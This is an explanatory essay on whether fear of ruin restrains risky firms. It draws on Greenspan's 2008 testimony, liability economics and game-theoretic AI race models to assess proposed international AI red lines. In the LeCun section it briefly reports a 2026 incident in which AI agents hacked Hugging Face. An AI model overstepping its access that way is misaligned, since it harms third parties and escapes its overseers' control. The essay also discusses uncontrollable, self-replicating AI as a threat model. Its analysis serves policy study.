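# Industries That Feared Disaster and Caused It Anyway, and What They Suggest About AI Developers

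## The claim that fear of ruin keeps companies safe

Companies that do dangerous work usually have their own reasons to avoid disaster, because a large enough accident can bankrupt them and damage the rest of their industry. Some economists, regulators and executives have concluded that this interest in survival prevents much of what safety rules are meant to prevent, and some people now apply the same reasoning to companies that build artificial intelligence. Alan Greenspan held this view of banks for decades, then partly retracted it in public on October 23, 2008, during a financial crisis.

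Greenspan had chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for 18 years. He told a House committee that people who had "looked to the self-interest of lending institutions" to protect shareholders, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief", according to the congressional hearing record. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked where he had gone wrong, Greenspan said he had presumed that self-interest made banks best placed to protect their own shareholders and equity. He later said he had found "a flaw in the model" he used to understand how the world works. He said this shocked him because he had seen forty years of considerable evidence that the model was working exceptionally well. He also said, "I still do not fully understand why it happened."

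Greenspan had trusted banks' knowledge as well as their desire to survive. In his experience as a regulator and in private banking, loan officers knew far more about their borrowers and the risks involved than even the Fed's best supervisors did. On that basis, he had successfully opposed tougher rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) as far back as 1994, as *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008) recounts.

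Greenspan retracted only part of the claim. When Waxman asked whether he had been wrong, Greenspan said "Partially", and he maintained that most derivatives markets were working well. He proposed only one specific rule, which would make firms that package loans into securities keep a meaningful share of those securities. He expected new regulation to matter less than investors' recent fright, which would make them exceptionally cautious. This is a weaker form of the old claim, in which self-interest works once people have suffered a loss, so it doesn't help against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

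### The same claim about AI

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument about AI at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He said AI would still run in a data center with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't ...". He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He also opposed rules meant to stall AI development.

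Yann LeCun bases much of his reasoning on a comparison with jet engines. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people in it. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way.

LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, but he has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he said he was unworried by that year's incidents of AI agents going astray, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed test environments, which puts the fault with the companies rather than the technology. Later that month in Seoul, he said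 that with suitable safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that progress comes too gradually for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and take over (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He does expect machines to match people in every domain some day, but says "we will still be their boss" even then (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

These statements contain two different ideas. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, distinguished them in 2023 when he commented on similar remarks LeCun had made on Twitter. One is that "there is no threat". The other is that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". Christiano observed that someone who holds the second view has grounds to support measuring the risk and building institutions that can slow down if it proves large.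 He thought the important disagreement was about how much warning people would get, and how reliably an institution like Meta would stop if it could not make AI safe.

The see-and-stop view is partly a claim about how companies behave when they have strong reasons to be careful. Other industries, such as banking and oil, have a long record that can help us judge that claim, though not whether superhuman AI is dangerous.

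### Why the claim would make red lines unnecessary

An international red line on AI is an agreement between states to prohibit a use or behavior of AI that they consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign for such limits run by two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its signatories include Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some senior people at AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign's launch release of September 22, 2025, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026.

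The organizers give examples but do not insist on a particular list. Some examples would restrict uses of AI, such as delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to it or conducting mass surveillance with it. Others would prohibit developers from building an AI that replicates itself without human authorization, or one that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

If the interest in survival restrains developers as LeCun's remark implies, prohibitions of this last kind forbid only what no sane developer would do. A company that expected an uncontrollable system to destroy it would not build one. The red line would be redundant, or at most a shared understanding that governments could write down without providing for inspectors or penalties. The campaign's organizers instead propose a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations,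 and an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. These measures make sense only if some developer would cross the line when nobody was checking.

The argument from survival interest does not apply to every red line, though. A company can make good money selling surveillance tools or chatbots that pass for human, and fear of ruin gives it no reason to stop. The claim is strongest for catastrophes that would destroy the developer along with everyone else.

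*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot deter behavior that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. It would therefore require developers to show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will stay within the red lines. Nuclear regulators require the same of plant operators, even if an operator doesn't yet know how to build a plant that reliable. The article concedes that developers of current language models probably could not meet such a standard. People who believe that fear of ruin keeps companies safe can agree that a fine adds no deterrence when a developer already faces the prospect of extinction. The disagreement is over whether that prospect will lead developers to demand such proof of themselves.

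Advocates of red lines also rely on an interest in survival, but that of states. The campaign's organizers argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and they point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties of the Cold War. So far that interest has not produced an agreement on AI. On November 23, 2026, just over a month before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two days later, a UN committee approved a far more modest text, which would affirm the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves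 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Guterres also gives a different history of the jet engine from LeCun's. He told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### What the claim needs in order to be true

"If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" is a short sentence, and the "you" in it covers a lot of people. It assumes that somebody at the company sees the danger for what it is, that this somebody is also the one who decides, and that the company can afford to stop. It takes for granted that the company would lose by going ahead. Spelled out, the claim has four conditions:

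- The firm must stand to lose enough.
- It must judge the probability roughly right.
- The people deciding must bear the loss.
- The firm must be able to hold back although its rivals may not.

A firm that falls short on any one of them may still avoid disaster through luck, conscience, or an inspector, but its fear of ruin no longer guarantees that it will.

Suppose a chemical firm worth $10 billion runs a plant with a one in a thousand chance each year of an explosion that would do $100 billion of harm. This is a tail risk, a very unlikely outcome with very large losses. A safety system costing $30 million a year would remove the danger. Without it, the average harm to society is $100 million a year (a thousandth of $100 billion), so the system is well worth buying.

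The system is a bad purchase for the owners. They can lose only the $10 billion that the firm is worth, which averages out to $10 million a year, a third of what the system costs. Limited liability caps their losses at what they invested, however large the harm. Someone who puts $1,000 into a friend's restaurant can lose that $1,000 but not their house, even if the food poisons customers. The remaining $90 billion of harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision.

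Explaining the mortgage collapse, Greenspan testified that too many lenders and packagers of loans believed they could create and sell securities so quickly that they never put their shareholders' capital at risk. They therefore had no incentive to check the quality of what they were selling.

Moral hazard weakens the firm's stake further. It means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver with full insurance takes a rental car down a track they would avoid in their own. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary who testified beside Greenspan, saw it in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that appeared to have government backing. They could borrow at government rates, which gave them a strong incentive to borrow heavily and buy whatever securities they could find. But Snow also said that traders may take regulation as an official seal of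 approval and do less checking of their own. If he was right, weak supervision can make traders less careful than no supervision would.

Limited liability would be almost irrelevant in a catastrophe that killed everyone, because the shareholders would die too. In this respect, the claim looks stronger for AI developers than for banks. Most of the harm would still fall on people outside the company, since a developer's owners and staff are a tiny fraction of the people at risk but collect a much larger fraction of the profit.

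If the chemical firm's owners faced the full $100 billion loss but its managers put the annual chance of an explosion at one in ten thousand, the expected loss would again be $10 million a year, and they would again turn down the safety system. They probably wouldn't discover their mistake soon, because even at the true rate the plant has about a 95 percent chance of running for fifty years without an explosion. Years without an accident also tend to lower estimates of the risk further, which is known as disaster myopia. Andrews reported that Greenspan had dismissed fears of a housing bust by arguing that American house prices had never fallen nationwide. At the hearing, Greenspan said that the data in banks' risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria".

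Suppose instead that the firm stands to lose everything and has the odds right. Somebody still has to approve the $30 million. A chief executive who stays five years has about a one in two hundred chance of being there when the plant explodes, and may earn a bonus on the money saved in every year it doesn't. Economists call this an agency problem, a gap between what is good for a firm and what is good for the people who make its decisions. Similarly, a quick sale at a low price may suit a real estate agent who wants the commission this week better than it suits the owner of the house.

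Even a firm with none of these troubles can lose to its rivals. A competitor that skips the safety system saves $30 million a year and can undercut the careful firm, which may lose its customers long before any explosion. Greenspan described similar pressure in the mortgage market, where demand for more loans to package "collapsed" lending standards from 2005 onward. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* warns of a "race to the bottom" among AI developers and the countries that host them.

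A careful firm may be worse off in AI than in the chemical business. A chemical company that is cautious at least keeps its own plant from exploding. But if an uncontrollable AI would ruin everyone, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) could still be ruined by a rival's AI, so its own restraint protects it much less. A rule that bound all frontier developers would change that. A developer that sincerely feared ruin and distrusted its competitors would therefore have a selfish reason to want red lines checked by inspectors.

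## Models of why a firm that fears ruin still takes the risk

A firm that fears ruin still has to decide how much risk of ruin to accept. In the simplest economic model, it compares its gain from a project, G, with its average loss from disaster, which is the probability of disaster, p, times the loss if one happens, L. The firm goes ahead if G is bigger than p × L, so it stops only when p exceeds G/L.

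Take a firm worth $100 billion that can earn $20 billion from a project. The project has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the firm and do $1 trillion of harm to society. The firm's expected loss is $5 billion, less than the $20 billion gain, so it proceeds. It would stop only if the chance of disaster were above 20 percent. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. If the firm's profit were the project's only benefit, society would be better off without the project at any risk above 2 percent.

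The people at this firm know the odds, take into account that they could lose the whole company, and would turn down the same project if the risk were 25 percent, so they are neither reckless nor mistaken. But at any risk between 2 and 20 percent, their fear of ruin is not enough to protect everyone else.

Under the rule, the firm keeps its $20 billion even if disaster follows, as when the owners have already paid themselves dividends. If the disaster took that money too, the firm would accept a risk of up to about 17 percent instead of 20. A firm might also dread bankruptcy more than the dollar loss alone, but it would have to treat its own ruin as a loss of ten times the firm's value to be as cautious as society would like.

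### When the firm can lose only what it owns

The gap between 2 and 20 percent exists because the firm bears only a tenth of the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the same gap for people and companies that face lawsuits in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay the damages a court might award. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than its $100 million.

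The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't build, and it may then spend too little on making the plant safe. The chemical firm that turned down a safety system made the second error. The $100 billion firm would make the same error if a $3 billion system cut the risk of disaster from 5 to 4 percent, because the reduction would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the firm. In Shavell's model, poorer firms take less care, and below some level of assets they take none.

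Those results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would accept the $3 billion system as proper care, the firm buys it, because doing so removes its entire $5 billion expected loss. This is why Shavell found that firms may take proper care under a negligence rule even when they couldn't pay for all the harm. But the rule removes only the losses a court would impose, so if the disaster itself would destroy the company, the system is again worth only $1 billion.

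Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If a government makes insurance compulsory, firms in the model take proper care as long as insurers can see what they do and set prices accordingly. If insurers can't, a fully insured firm takes no care at all. Shavell also considered direct safety regulation, which works even when a firm can pay very little, provided the regulator knows what to require. Criminal penalties are another option, since they threaten people with something worse than losing their assets.

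Real companies seem to take less care when they have less to lose. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) found that US firms' water pollution above their legal limits rose 50 percent as they approached bankruptcy. A company may not lose what it owns if nobody can prove it caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

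The cap on losses may matter less for the largest AI developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups might go bankrupt. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, had expected the cap to be the main problem but concluded that competition was a bigger one. That conclusion applies to harms of around $20 billion, whereas a $1 trillion disaster would have exceeded the net assets of all of these companies.

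### A bonus that pays like an option

The calculation changes again if the person deciding is a manager who receives a bonus of 1 percent of what the project earns, or $200 million, and pays nothing back if the project ends in disaster. This bonus resembles a stock option, which lets its holder buy shares later at a price agreed today. The holder profits if the share price rises and can choose not to buy if it collapses.

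The manager has a G of $200 million and an L of zero, so no value of p would make them stop. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, the owners would expect to lose $30 billion to gain $20 billion, so they would want to cancel the project. The manager would still collect $200 million. Holding the bonus back until the danger has passed helps only a little, because the manager would still expect $140 million.

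Options also become more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens, so a manager with such a bonus has a reason to seek risk. If a project is equally likely to make or lose $10 billion, the owners break even on average, while the manager's expected bonus is $50 million. Doubling the stakes raises the expected bonus to $100 million, but the owners still only break even on average.

Paying the manager in shares removes this problem. A manager who owns 1 percent of the firm stands to gain $200 million or lose $1 billion, and so has the same 20 percent threshold as any other owner. They may be even more careful if their whole fortune is in the company, since other shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of firms. But even a manager who acts as the owners wish will accept ten times as much risk as society would, because the owners are in the same position as Shavell's utility.

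A disaster that killed the manager would be different, because nobody can walk away from it with a bonus.

### A rival whose disaster would ruin both

Suppose the firm has a rival with the same project and an independent 5 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin both companies. If both proceed, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 percent. If the first firm abstains, the rival's 5 percent risk remains, so abstaining removes only 4.75 percentage points of risk. This saves the firm $4.75 billion on average, slightly less than the $5 billion it would save if it had no rival.

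That difference is small. A rival matters much more if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that either both firms would run into it or neither would. Abstaining then wouldn't reduce the firm's risk, and the firm would go ahead however likely ruin was. A rival also matters more if it takes the cautious firm's customers. If abstaining would shrink the firm from $100 billion to $60 billion, for example, the firm would go ahead even if its own project had a 60 percent chance of ruining it.

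Two firms can reach an outcome neither wants even if neither loses customers. The table shows one firm's expected worth in billions of dollars, including the $20 billion if it goes ahead, at different levels of risk per project.

| Risk of each project | Both stop | Only this firm goes ahead | Only the rival goes ahead | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 115 | 95 | 110.3 |
| 15% | 100 | 105 | 85 | 92.3 |
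| 25% | 100 | 95 | 75 | 76.3 |
| 30% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 69 |

At 5 percent, both firms are better off if both go ahead, so neither would want a rule against it. At 15 percent, each firm does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but they end up with $92.3 billion each instead of the $100 billion they could have had, so both would gain from a rule that bound them. At 25 percent, each firm would stop if it could count on the other to stop, but otherwise it would do slightly better by going ahead. Each firm stops regardless of what the other does only at about 28 percent and above.

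In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found a similar division in a more general model of two firms whose research might end both their profits. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Firms facing high risk therefore need confidence in each other, while those facing low risk need something that deters cheating.

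*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Bueno de Mesquita added that this pressure may explain why some firms themselves call for regulation.

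One remedy is to make each developer liable for the ruin it might cause. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) calculates how large a developer's private liability would have to be for waiting to become worthwhile again. But if that amount is more than the developer owns, a court can't collect it in full, and Shavell's problem returns.

### The race to build the first AI

In the examples so far, each firm can only accept or refuse a fixed risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose how much risk to take. The paper first appeared as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

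In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so in this example the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

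A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

These teams cut safety even though their interest in survival is about as strong as possible. No outcome is worse for them than disaster, limited liability doesn't reduce their losses, and they know exactly how much danger they add by cutting safety.

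If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and μ and e are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Winning is then worth 0.5, because half of all wins end in disaster. If one team lowered its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point, which would gain it half a point of value. But it would also lose half a point, because the half of races it would have won anyway would each be one point more likely to end in disaster. Neither team therefore gains by changing its safety level. If both had started at 0.9, winning would have been worth more, and each would have cut safety to improve its chances.

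In this version of the model, the safety level is μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, they would choose full safety. If nobody minded who won, fear of disaster would be enough to keep everyone careful. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. When μ is close to zero, the teams take almost no precautions.

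Armstrong and his co-authors did not expect their result about knowledge. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in a race where μ is 2, which means the most skilled team's advantage is worth twice as much as abandoning all safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
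| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that finds out it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 lets it choose a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could profitably overtake it.

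However, a race in which every team knows every team's capability can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own, if skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The model does not settle whether the shared danger or the prize for coming first speeds up the race more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two. In Gan's model, three labs race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest,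 they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 4 percent.

Gan found that removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90 percent of that gap. That figure comes from removing the contest first and then making each lab count the full danger it creates. Averaging over both orders lowers it to 65 percent, and the average would be 44 percent if racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not evidence that either is right. The model does suggest that the prize can matter as much as the shared danger. It also suggests that one lab's restraint achieves little, because when a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

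### Dreading extinction and deploying anyway

These models describe competitors who weigh a catastrophe against their own profit or victory. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that caring deeply about humanity isn't enough to make someone behave differently.

Her main example is a person who must either deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call the project off. This person believes that models will threaten humanity's existence once they reach some unknown size, and sees a 1 percent chance that this model is that large. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. Calling off the project would badly damage their career and would save, in expectation, 1 percent of humanity's future.

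This is the G/L rule with careers in place of dollars. If humanity's future is worth ten careers to this person, a 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of a tenth of a career. If calling off the project would end their career, they would deploy at any risk up to 10 percent. To stop at 1 percent, they would have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. The decision may also come up again with the next model. Twenty decisions with a 1 percent risk each add up to an 18 percent chance of extinction.

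Grace also argues that if someone expects others to deploy a dangerous system anyway, refusing to deploy it gives up the benefit and prevents very little harm. Many people could reason this way at once, including people who would never have deployed the system if the choice had been theirs alone. Users can reason the same way. Grace imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. This person believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and is bothered by it, but their own purchase would add so little to the problem that they won't pay $9,900 more for the human lawyer.

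Her examples are most convincing when the danger is far off or each person's contribution is small. She expected that in many scenarios decades would pass between the decisions and the disaster, and people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves today. If the disaster could come within a few years, the person deploying the model would be risking their own life and their children's, and many people would want much more than a career in return. Even then, they would be less cautious if they expected others to go ahead, since their own restraint would no longer save them.

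### When the models predict care

The same models predict restraint when all four conditions of the survival argument hold. The $100 billion firm stops if one owner makes the decision, has no rivals and can see that the risk is 25 percent. It would also stop at a risk of 5 percent if it had to bear the full $1 trillion.

Fear of bankruptcy can make a firm spend too much on safety or too little, depending on what is more likely to bankrupt it. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from the cost of an accident or from poor profits. If accidents are the greater threat, the firm may spend more on safety than society needs, to protect its future earnings. If poor profits are the greater threat, safety spending itself brings bankruptcy closer, so a firm that wants to survive takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout suspects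 that many AI startups are in the second group, because falling behind a competitor is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

Rivals can also restrain each other without a government. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that a firm that gets too far ahead pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and the firms race if they expect a race. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but never rules out a race.

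"High" and "low" here are relative to the firms' profits, since the model leaves out harm to anyone else. A risk low enough for firms to race may still be far too high for the public. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds.

This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other, so a team that learns its position can only use that knowledge to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also reward a rival's restraint by slowing down themselves. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, two rational firms that learn immediately when the other stops will both stop by a certain point, as long as the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going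 further. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. If each firm also seriously doubts that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, they always race to disaster. But faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Competition can make firms too slow to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms deploy too early when moving first gives them an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Holding back protects them only if they are still able to learn from the first firm's mistake after it happens.

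### What the models cannot show

These models show that a firm can fear ruin, reason correctly and still take a risk that is bad for everyone, sometimes including itself. They can't show how often this happens, because that depends on G, L and p, and nobody has measured any of them for advanced AI. In the two-firm example, both firms are happy to proceed when p is 5 percent, both would welcome a binding rule when it is 15 percent, and both would stop without a rule when it is 30 percent. People who disagree about whether developers need red lines may just be assuming different numbers.

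The models also assume that firms are more calculating than they really are. Most leave out conscience, internal dissent and the possibility that a founder cares more about being first than about money. People may respond more to their position in a race than to the odds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk, and found that falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. An artificial race can't show that executives would do the same, but it gives some reason to doubt that they would simply compare p with G/L.

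Most importantly, the models usually assume that firms know the true risk, p. The $100 billion firm would stop if it knew the risk was 25 percent, but not if its managers underestimated the risk, as the chemical firm's managers did.

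## Why people underestimate rare disasters

Managers have to estimate the yearly chance that their firm will be ruined. They usually rely on past experience, but they have little experience of rare disasters.

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, the economists Guttentag and Herring (1986) studied how estimates of the risk of rare disasters go wrong. During the 1970s large banks lent more and more to foreign borrowers, and for years this looked safer than lending at home. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29 percent of its foreign loans and 0.70 percent of its domestic ones. A debt crisis broke out in August 1982. Eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their equity (the owners' stake in the bank) to five countries that were struggling to pay, and three of those banks had lent more than twice their equity.

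Guttentag and Herring defined disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks, meaning very infrequent events with very large potential effects. They traced it to two mental shortcuts. The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a crash last year seems more likely to recur than one from 1931. The threshold heuristic is treating a probability as zero once it seems low enough, which saves managers' attention. Together, these shortcuts lead managers to lower their estimate as more time passes since the last disaster, and eventually to ignore the risk.

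Suppose a bank faces a 4 percent chance of a wave of defaults every year. Just after one such wave, its managers might estimate the chance at 10 percent and lend cautiously. Fifteen years later they might estimate it at 2 percent and lend much more, and ten years after that they might stop discussing it. The chance is still 4 percent, but the bank would now lose far more in a wave of defaults.

By the 1970s, four decades had passed since foreign countries last defaulted in large numbers, and most of the bankers who remembered those defaults had left the business. The few who remained could tell themselves that the world had changed because it now had an International Monetary Fund. The earlier defaults had also followed a long quiet period. Investors in the United States bought some 800 issues of foreign bonds in the 1920s and saw no major default before 1930. By 1937, 84 percent of those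 bonds were in some degree of default.

Guttentag and Herring argued that competition can drive out careful banks rather than those that misjudge their risks. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a crisis that wipes out a whole class of loans. A careful bank has to charge about $2 a year extra on every $100 it lends. A bank that treats the risk as zero charges nothing extra and takes the customers, and it has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without a crisis. Unlike the firms in the economists' races, which gamble knowingly, this bank doesn't see the risk, and for a decade or more its accounts will probably look better than its careful rival's.

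Senior bankers also believed they could get out in time. They kept many loans short-term so that they could refuse to renew them when trouble appeared. This can work for one well-informed bank but not for all of them, because a debtor country rarely has the money to repay everyone at once. If the banks all rush to leave, they are likely to start the crisis. Because they expected to get out, the banks also had less reason to find out how large the risk was. LeCun's see-and-stop view relies on a similar confidence that the warning will come early enough to act on.

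The banks were slow to react when warnings came, and some made new short-term loans to troubled countries just before the crisis. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to ignore or explain away evidence that their past decisions were unwise.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England later quantified disaster myopia in the banks of 2008, but Guttentag and Herring doubted that anyone could prove it in a particular case. A bank that fails in a crisis may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. Without knowing the true probability, nobody can show that the bank's estimate was too low, even after the crisis.

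### How little a clean record proves

Arithmetic can show how much a quiet period ought to reassure anyone. If the chance of disaster is p every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a quiet record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

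The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call the result a 95 percent upper bound. Thirty years without a disaster give a bound of about 3/30, or one in ten (9.5 percent without the approximation). A firm with that record may therefore still face a risk of nearly one in ten every year.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still plausible | Chance of a record this clean if the true risk is 1% a year |
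|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The chemical firm's managers, who underestimated a yearly risk of one in a thousand, would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to rule that risk out. An industry with 300 plants could provide that many years of evidence in a decade, but only if the plants were similar and nobody was changing them.

The real risk may be far below this upper bound. It is also reasonable to worry less as quiet years go by. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, someone who starts by considering every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible should estimate the risk at 1/(n + 2) after n quiet years. That is about 3 percent after thirty years and 1.6 percent after sixty, and it never reaches zero. Guttentag and Herring acknowledged in a footnote that Bayesian updating of this kind can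 nevertheless produce the same behavior as the availability heuristic when shocks are very far apart.

More seriously, the danger may change while the record builds up. Guttentag and Herring gave the example of a plain that floods about once in 25 years. If the land and climate stay the same, several centuries of records will give a good estimate of the risk. Economies don't stay the same for that long. In the late 1970s the debts of borrowing countries were growing and interest rates were becoming more volatile, so the quiet years came from a safer period than the one the banks were entering. Yet judging by the extra interest they charged, lenders thought Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay had become less likely to default between 1976 and 1980.

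A clean record is also weak evidence of a firm's skill if many firms are taking the same risk. Of 100 firms that each run a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, about 60 will get through a decade without one, and all of them can truthfully tell a regulator that they have a clean record.

### Learning the odds by experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people choose differently when they have to discover the odds for themselves. In most earlier experiments, psychologists had told people the odds. Psychologists once thought that people generally give unlikely events too much weight, which would make disaster myopia surprising.

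In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa made a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each click showed a random outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of the six choices, so 25 students in each group made each choice.

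| Choice | Took the first option when told the odds | Took the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
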